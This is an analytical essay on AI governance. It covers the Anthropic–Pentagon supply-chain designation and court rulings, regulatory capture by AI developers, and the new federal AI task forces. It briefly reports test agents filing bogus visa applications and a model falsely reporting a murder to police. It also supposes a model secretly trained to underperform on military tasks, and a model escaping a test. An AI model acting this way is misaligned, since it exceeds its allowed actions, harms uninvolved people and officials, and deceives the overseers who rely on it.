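A seller gains leverage when the customer depends on its product. Until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, as Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*. Claude was also one of the models in Maven, a Palantir system that US forces were using in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University said that removing Claude would be "painful for all involved".

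The seller can use that position to insist on limits, but it may be unable to enforce them. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic the contract in July 2025 and gave OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling at around the same time. Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

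That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

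Dario Amodei opposed letting Claude kill without supervision because he thought it was not yet reliable enough. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy more location records than any human staff could read, then use a model to turn them into a profile of every person in a city. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

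Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the military planned them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would understandably object to that.

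Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers federal systems, if it refused. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can force companies to supply what is needed for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

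Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred these companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as an army base caterer's payroll.

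Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department immediately began cutting ties. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military use. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei, who had just lost the customer to OpenAI, told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Some contractors, including Lockheed Martin, also began to distance themselves from Anthropic, according to Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective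 immediately"*.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations have to be challenged in different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the case about the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which applies only to the military. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on federal supply chains.

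| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Other actions under review | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
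| Ruling | Lin, 27 August 2026: mostly for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to object | Inadequate | Adequate |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled in August that they violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win only by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

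Lin relied heavily on a four-page memo in which Michael justified the § 3252 designation. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown during the negotiations, partly because the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon had worked under the same limits for about two years without calling them a security risk, and it kept negotiating after the designation. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

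She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which Congress wrote with hostile saboteurs in mind. The government admitted that Hegseth had no authority to ban all commercial dealings, according to Mondaq (2026). Anthropic lost on its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers.

The D.C. Circuit majority did not need to find that an adversary was involved, because § 4713 applies to any person. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the supplier's motive is irrelevant on this reading. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends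 on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over what counts as a supply-chain risk, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

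Whether malice matters depends on how one reads "otherwise manipulate", the general phrase at the end of a list. Courts often assume that such a phrase has a meaning similar to the items before it, in which case it should mean something like sabotage. The majority answered that people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm. "Extract data", another item in the list, is also fairly neutral, which supports the majority's reading. But that reading is broad enough to cover a drone maker that programs its drones not to fly near airports. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the maker was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, but judges rarely second-guess such findings.

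### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts can be right about their own statute, because one statute refers to "an adversary" and the other to "any person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Hegseth first threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Lin answered that the press had already covered the dispute by then. Michael's memo supports her view, as do the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attack Anthropic's politics at length. The size of the punishment also points towards retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the two broadest bans.

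The courts also differed on the technology. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model the military has installed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The court also took into account past refusals of government users' requests. Lin had considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it learned of it.

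The Pentagon runs its own tests on new versions of Claude, so the remaining risk is that Anthropic trains in a restriction the testers miss, such as one that makes the model refuse only in a situation nobody thought to test. Lin replied that the government had no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, and that other companies' models are just as hard to inspect.

Whether an earlier hearing would have helped depends partly on one's view of the technology. Lin thought that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding if officials had asked. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In its later petition, Anthropic quotes the majority as saying that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision.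 That may be true, but it is an odd defence of the process, because the process is meant to let officials change their minds.

### What the rulings left in place

After both rulings, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It could not stop them from using Claude for other work, and the president's ban for all federal agencies no longer stood. Four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, Amodei signed the White House accord on AI safety with the president.

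On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic's supporters included the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government told the court on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026).

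The D.C. Circuit appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few such petitions.

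The government had appealed Lin's temporary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There appears to be no public report of an appeal of her August ruling, and the usual 60-day deadline for filing one passed in late October.

### Should a supplier decide what the military may do?

In March, a Pentagon official said the military "will not allow a vendor to insert itself into ...", according to Thubron in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. The democratic case for this principle is strong. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and even most of Anthropic's shareholders have little control over the company. If a few suppliers of essential software could each forbid the uses they disliked, they would hold a good deal of power over defence policy without answering to anyone.

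In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander who plans an operation around Claude needs to know beforehand whether it will do the work.

But the principle only gives the Pentagon a reason to switch suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, and does not justify a ban on unrelated business. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her August ruling left the Pentagon free to do that.

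The word "lawful" is also less reassuring than it sounds. There may be no statute or court decision about something a new technology makes possible. The government's own lawyers then decide what the law allows, often in secret, and they can take a broad view of the government's powers. When Lin asked the government's lawyer during the litigation whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not say yes or no.

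### May a supplier refuse?

Anthropic claims a right to refuse a use of its product and to explain the refusal publicly without punishment. The right to speak is fairly secure, because the D.C. Circuit found that officials had acted for a reason other than Anthropic's criticism and did not hold that they may punish criticism. The ruling weakened the right to refuse, because a company's restrictions on use can now be grounds for excluding it. Anthropic argues that US companies therefore risk punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

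A company that declines to sell something differs from an official who disobeys an order, because the company never owed the government its work. It may also know things the customer does not. Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons was partly a technical claim about when Claude makes mistakes, which a buyer would normally want to hear from the manufacturer.

Whether a supplier refuses openly or secretly matters a lot. When Anthropic writes a limit into a contract, officials can read it and decide whether to sign. If it secretly trained a model to perform badly at certain military tasks, officials would lose that choice and soldiers might discover the limit in combat. The Pentagon said it feared such secret changes. Requiring suppliers to disclose every restriction they knowingly train into a model would address much of this fear without forcing them to drop any restrictions.

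A company's refusal is usually a weak check on the state. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop a use it had forbidden, and it had rivals the Pentagon could turn to. Suppose the Pentagon wants something that Anthropic has refused, and four other suppliers each have a 50 per cent chance of refusing too. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). If punishing Anthropic cuts each supplier's chance of refusing to 20 per cent, the chance that all four refuse falls below 0.2 per cent.

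Refusal works best when a company has no real competitors, as was briefly true of Anthropic in the classified cloud. That is also when its power over an elected government is hardest to justify. The next company to refuse may have worse reasons. It could withhold its model during a crisis because it dislikes the president's foreign policy, or invent a moral objection to get a higher price.

Anthropic's refusal at least started a public debate about a contract term. If the company had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", far fewer people would have asked what the law allows. This benefit depends on the company being free to talk about the dispute, which is a good reason to protect a supplier's speech even if one thinks the Pentagon should be free to drop the supplier.

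### Limits set by Congress

Some people think neither Hegseth nor Amodei should settle such questions. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief on Anthropic's side at the D.C. Circuit, has argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

A statute could require a human decision before any AI system kills someone, or forbid agencies to build profiles of Americans from purchased data without a warrant. It would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, so the government could not avoid the limit by switching to a more willing company. It would also fit the Pentagon's own principle, because a use that Congress has banned is no longer lawful. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, but the department issued that directive itself and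 can change it.

Congress is slow, though, and legislators may struggle to learn whether the military obeys a limit on classified uses. Congress could also authorise a use that Anthropic still considers unsafe. The company would then need a right to refuse as much as before, but its claim to know better than elected representatives would be harder to defend.

Congress could also change § 4713 by replacing "any person" with "an adversary". The Pentagon could still choose its suppliers through ordinary purchasing decisions, but it would need more than a disagreement over contract terms to label one a security risk. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports could reveal when a system fails, but they would not determine what the military may use it for.

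## How developers gain influence over the governments that check them

The Pentagon punished a developer for refusing its demands. The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which officials who should restrain an industry instead steer policy towards its interests.

### Stigler's theory and the demand for proof

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He concluded that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests, as Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future*. Many people had assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. Companies can ask the state for subsidies, but subsidies attract new competitors, so Stigler thought an established industry would often prefer rules that keep competitors out.

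His argument depends on who has enough at stake to act. Suppose a change in the rules is worth $1 billion to an industry and costs 330 million people $2 billion. Each person loses about $6, which is hardly worth a phone call to a politician. If five companies share the gain equally, each gets $200 million and would pay for a $10 million campaign alone. If 5,000 companies share it, each gets $200,000 and none would. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, so on this theory they should be good at getting the rules they want.

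But a rule that an industry likes may still be a good rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think scholars have been too quick to treat such rules as signs of capture. They ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move. Showing that policy moved in this way requires some account of what the public interest was.

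After the industry and investors objected, Trump's June order on voluntary testing cut the draft's 90-day review window to 30 days. The policy clearly moved towards the industry's position, and the objections are a plausible cause. Calling this capture would also require showing that the public needed the longer review, since an honest official could have decided that 30 days was enough.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. It adds that other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers and health-care companies, would also have reasons to influence an AI regulator.

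Ordinary advocacy is different because other people can see it and answer it. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported on the requests that several developers published in March 2025 for the government's AI plan. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models and warned against overly broad disclosure rules. Anthropic asked the government to improve its ability to test models and to tighten controls on chip exports, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Trump's later order against state AI laws resembled Google's request, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove capture.

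Officials also need expert advice from developers. An engineer who explains why a containment test fails helps the agency, as long as the agency can check what she says and also hears from people with other interests.

Dickinson cites the risk of capture to argue against special laws for AI. He expects large technology companies to shape such laws and benefit from them, so he would rely on courts applying general rules about fraud, contracts and harm. In assessing this argument, it helps to distinguish, as Carpenter and Moss do, between strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. California's incident-reporting rule, for instance, may be too narrow and still be better than none. Companies can also exploit the fear of capture. The LessWrong text *reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase for an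 industry that cries "capture" to oppose regulation.

### What experts worry about

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals over others. They worried more about companies escaping rules than about the kind of capture Stigler described, in which companies seek rules that shut out competitors.

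Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10 and information management in nine. Seven interviews covered the industry's high status, which can make officials defer to it, and seven covered its influence over the media.

These numbers count the experts who thought of each channel and don't measure how much influence passes through it. Seventeen interviews are also a small sample, and the study came out before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections.

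### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to just over $3 million over the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though that covered lobbying on all its business, not just AI.

In the bargaining model, a company spends money this way to lower *p*, the probability that a law passes. If the law would cost the company $1 billion, lowering *p* by one percentage point is worth $10 million. A campaign that lowered *p* by ten points would be worth $100 million, which helps explain why companies also fund political committees.

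In the United States, a "super PAC" may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections in 2026 through its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

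On these figures, Leading the Future and Meta had over nine times as much money as Anthropic gave. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since a company that already tests its models carefully may gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

The effect of this money is hard to determine. Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that Fairshake's influence came mostly from marketing and that evidence that it swung elections was weak. But a legislator who believes that a vote for an AI law will bring $5 million of hostile advertising may still avoid the vote, even if the advertisements would have changed very little.

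The Democrats' gains in November do not show whether Leading the Future's spending had an effect, because the committee supports candidates from both parties. Donors also like to back probable winners, so a committee's success rate is weak evidence of its effect. A fairer test would compare similar races with and without the spending, and then look at how the winners vote.

Companies have other ways to please a president. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an openly hostile article, mentions technology companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom and their need for government contracts. It adds that being close to the president may become a liability if the new Democratic majorities start to investigate.

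### People, information and the agenda

Government and industry also develop sympathies and contacts when staff move between them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI adviser as a temporary "special government employee" and later opposed the 90-day testing draft. Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of the government's new AI task force, was formerly managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund Leading the Future.

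A career like Kupor's is not proof of bias. A government that hired nobody from the industry would have few officials who understood it, and an official who hopes for a private job may be tough on companies to show her skill. But there is good evidence that contacts are valuable. A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and two colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

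*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone, even though developers' control of technical information should give them a further advantage. The study covered 2,664 substantial comments on AI policy across ten US federal agencies. If companies used comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, they should have cited a lot of it. But at equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

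A developer's main advantage is the evidence it has not published. OpenAI could describe an internal test in a comment without citing anything, and no university could look the test up. Businesses may also leave some of the legal citation to trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

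Even a good comment may not change a rule much. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text. But they also cite research that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

The experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel. It is perhaps the hardest to measure, because it affects which options officials consider at all. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives the example of a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the high-risk category narrowly for general-purpose systems. The final AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, so OpenAI did not keep them off the agenda. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describes the industry's control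 of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. Developers have also drawn attention to dangers that call for regulation, as Amodei did in September, which suggests that they don't only want less of it.

The agenda also depends on whether critics can afford to speak. Transformer reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had issued subpoenas to more nonprofits than previously known. A company in a lawsuit may have a proper reason to demand documents, but the legal bills hurt a group with five employees much more than they hurt OpenAI.

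### A government with a stake

A government may regulate a developer lightly even without being lobbied, because restricting the developer would hurt the government too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments regulate companies they also depend on for operations and, in some cases, investments and taxes. The Pentagon's use of Claude and California's budget surplus are examples. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that exclusive contracts and land deals for data centres are tying the US government to a few large companies.

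The US government also has a direct financial interest in companies that make AI chips. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, mostly by converting grants for chip factories into shares. It gains when Intel's share price rises, but it gave up most of the control that shares usually bring by taking no board seat and promising to vote with the board on most matters.

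That same month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in exchange for export licences. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China if the government received 25 per cent. Export controls are supposed to keep dangerous technology away from rivals, but on those terms the government would lose $2.5 billion by refusing a licence for $10 billion of chip sales.

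A government already gains from every company's profits through taxes, which apply to all companies alike, but owning shares in Intel gives officials a reason to favour it over its competitors. Public ownership still has some merit, because taxpayers would otherwise carry some of the risk and get none of the gain. A fund with no say over licences or safety rules could hold the shares with less conflict of interest.

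### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Kupor helps lead. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and public-interest groups.

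Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The three vice chairs are Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

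The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report to Trump is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's own report is to cover, among other subjects, the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

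Incidents at Anthropic had already tested the Force. Between May and August, agents in Anthropic's tests submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One of the company's models also falsely reported a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and reported them, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

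The Force's leaders responded that telling the government and repairing the harm were "not optional" and that late notice "will not be tolerated", but they did not say what the penalty would be. The charter proposes to examine whether developers should have a legal duty to report such incidents, which suggests that no federal law yet requires what the leaders were demanding.

The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time. The Force can challenge decisions, and Michael is building a reporting system that should help it detect problems. But membership in the Force does not give anyone the power to order a developer to stop a test.

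The Force's members have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hegseth has already blacklisted a supplier. A company will probably take a warning from these officials seriously, even if the Force itself can't fine anyone. But as with other informal threats, a court would have little to review if the company gave in.

### The Justice Department's task force

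A memorandum of 13 October created the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which brings together the department's criminal and civil cases about AI and recommends which to prioritise. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, and its members come from the FBI and from divisions including antitrust and national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

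This body is backed by prosecutors. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI to commit fraud or otherwise break the law. A developer could fall into the last group, but most of the memorandum is about protecting American AI from misuse by others.

Under the memorandum, prosecutors should tell the task force, when it asks, that they are opening an AI case, and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, for example if evidence might disappear. The memorandum says notification should not slow cases down, and notification does not seem to require anyone's approval. National Law Review still expects it to slow investigations somewhat and to give companies' lawyers another place to make their case. This access could prevent a mistaken prosecution, but it could also help a well-connected developer more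 than a small one.

The task force also took over the staff and open matters of the group set up in January to challenge state AI laws. That group's founding memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes Trump's view that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". The task force may therefore coordinate a fraud case against a developer while helping that developer by suing California over its AI laws.

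### Promotion and supervision in one place

The case for central coordination is fairly strong. The summer's incidents involved computer crime, consumer protection and national security, which different agencies handle. If each agency demands its own report, a developer may spend the first days writing reports instead of containing its AI agents, while no agency gets a full account of what happened. Clayton wants a frank dialogue that keeps the government informed without holding developers back, and he points to how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. A government that wants its AI industry to succeed also has good reason to prevent a disaster that would turn voters against the industry.

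But the two aims will sometimes conflict, and the administration has said which matters more. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states in its purpose clause that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor described the Force's goal as making sure "that we continue to win", and doing so responsibly. He also said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, and he wants officials to be able to verify it and take enforcement action.

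Suppose the Force learns that a leading model has escaped from a test, and that a proper fix would delay the model's release by four months. An official responsible only for safety would ask whether the fix is necessary. Clayton and his colleagues would also have to ask whether the delay lets a Chinese company catch up. They might still make the right decision, but the public could not easily tell whether safety or competition had decided it.

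Ferguson's position is especially awkward because he leads an agency that is investigating two developers and helps to lead a body that exists to keep American developers ahead. Michael's position raises the opposite worry. He wrote the memo that a judge found retaliatory, and Anthropic will have to report its failures through a system he built. A developer in that position may fear that its candour will be used against it.

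Democrats have complained about the Force's lack of a legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. The next president could abolish it, and Congress has set no standard for judging its work.

### Expertise, cooling-off periods and disclosure

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for AI research. An agency with its own experts depends less on what companies tell it. The obstacle is pay, because most US civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year and a leading developer may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Hiring 50 evaluators at a full cost of $600,000 each, for example, would come to $30 million a year, or $6 million from each of the five leading developers if a levy covered it. That is a small sum, but Congress would have to allow the salaries, and the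 evaluators might still leave for a company.

Cooling-off periods address those departures. US law bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for one year, and some for two. It generally does not stop them from taking a job with a developer and advising its lobbyists behind the scenes. A longer and broader ban would close that gap, but it would also deter some of the few people an AI agency most needs to hire. Paying former officials during the waiting period would reduce that deterrent.

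Disclosure is a cheaper remedy, and Wei and colleagues also call for stronger transparency and ethics rules and better access for civil society. US lobbyists must report how much they spend and on which subjects, but not which officials they met or what they asked for. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. A public record of meetings would let a university or campaign group answer a developer's argument before the official decides. It would miss informal conversations, such as those at dinners, and would help only if someone read it.

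### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Assigning promotion and supervision to separate agencies would address the conflict between them most directly. A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. This made some sense at first, because most people who understood reactors worked for the commission or its contractors. By the early 1970s, some of the commission's experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as planned, and critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to help the industry.

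Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The following January a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

The split did not end the problem. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator. The new agency had inherited the old one's regulatory staff and presumably many of their habits.

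Later critics made the opposite complaint, that nuclear regulators were too slow and cautious. A safety agency gets the blame for an accident but little credit for a reactor that runs well, so it has a reason to be cautious. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI safety agency could become too cautious in the same way, and the delays would do more harm because AI models are out of date within months.

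Even so, a separate agency makes the conflict visible. If the promoters want a model released and the safety agency objects, two sets of officials have to argue, and Congress or a court can ask each for its reasons. In a single task force, one official may weigh both sides privately. Senator Warner's proposed AI Safety Board would have legal powers that the Super Intelligence Force lacks, but his bill puts it in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Congress would need to protect the board's budget and appointments from the rest of the department to avoid repeating the arrangement it ended in 1974.

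## How governments are held to account

Even a separate safety agency would need oversight. A government can do too little to restrain developers, or it can misuse its power by punishing a company that criticises it or turning AI against its own opponents. A company that officials punish finds out at once and can usually afford lawyers, but people whom officials fail to protect may not find out until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then.

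### What courts can review

A court usually needs a decision to review. In the Anthropic cases, judges had a designation, a memo and several public posts to examine. If the Pentagon had instead ignored a dangerous flaw in Claude, a judge might have had nothing to strike down.

The leading American case on agency inaction is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. It reasoned that an agency knows better than a judge how to use its limited staff, and that an agency that declines to act uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property.

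Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its legal duties. Another law lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that courts can compel only specific steps the agency is legally required to take.

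If the FTC closes its inquiry into OpenAI without bringing a case, Hugging Face almost certainly cannot force the agency to sue. A court could more easily enforce a statute that required an agency to inspect a developer within 30 days of every serious incident, because the judge would only have to check whether the inspection took place. The person suing would still have to show a concrete injury.

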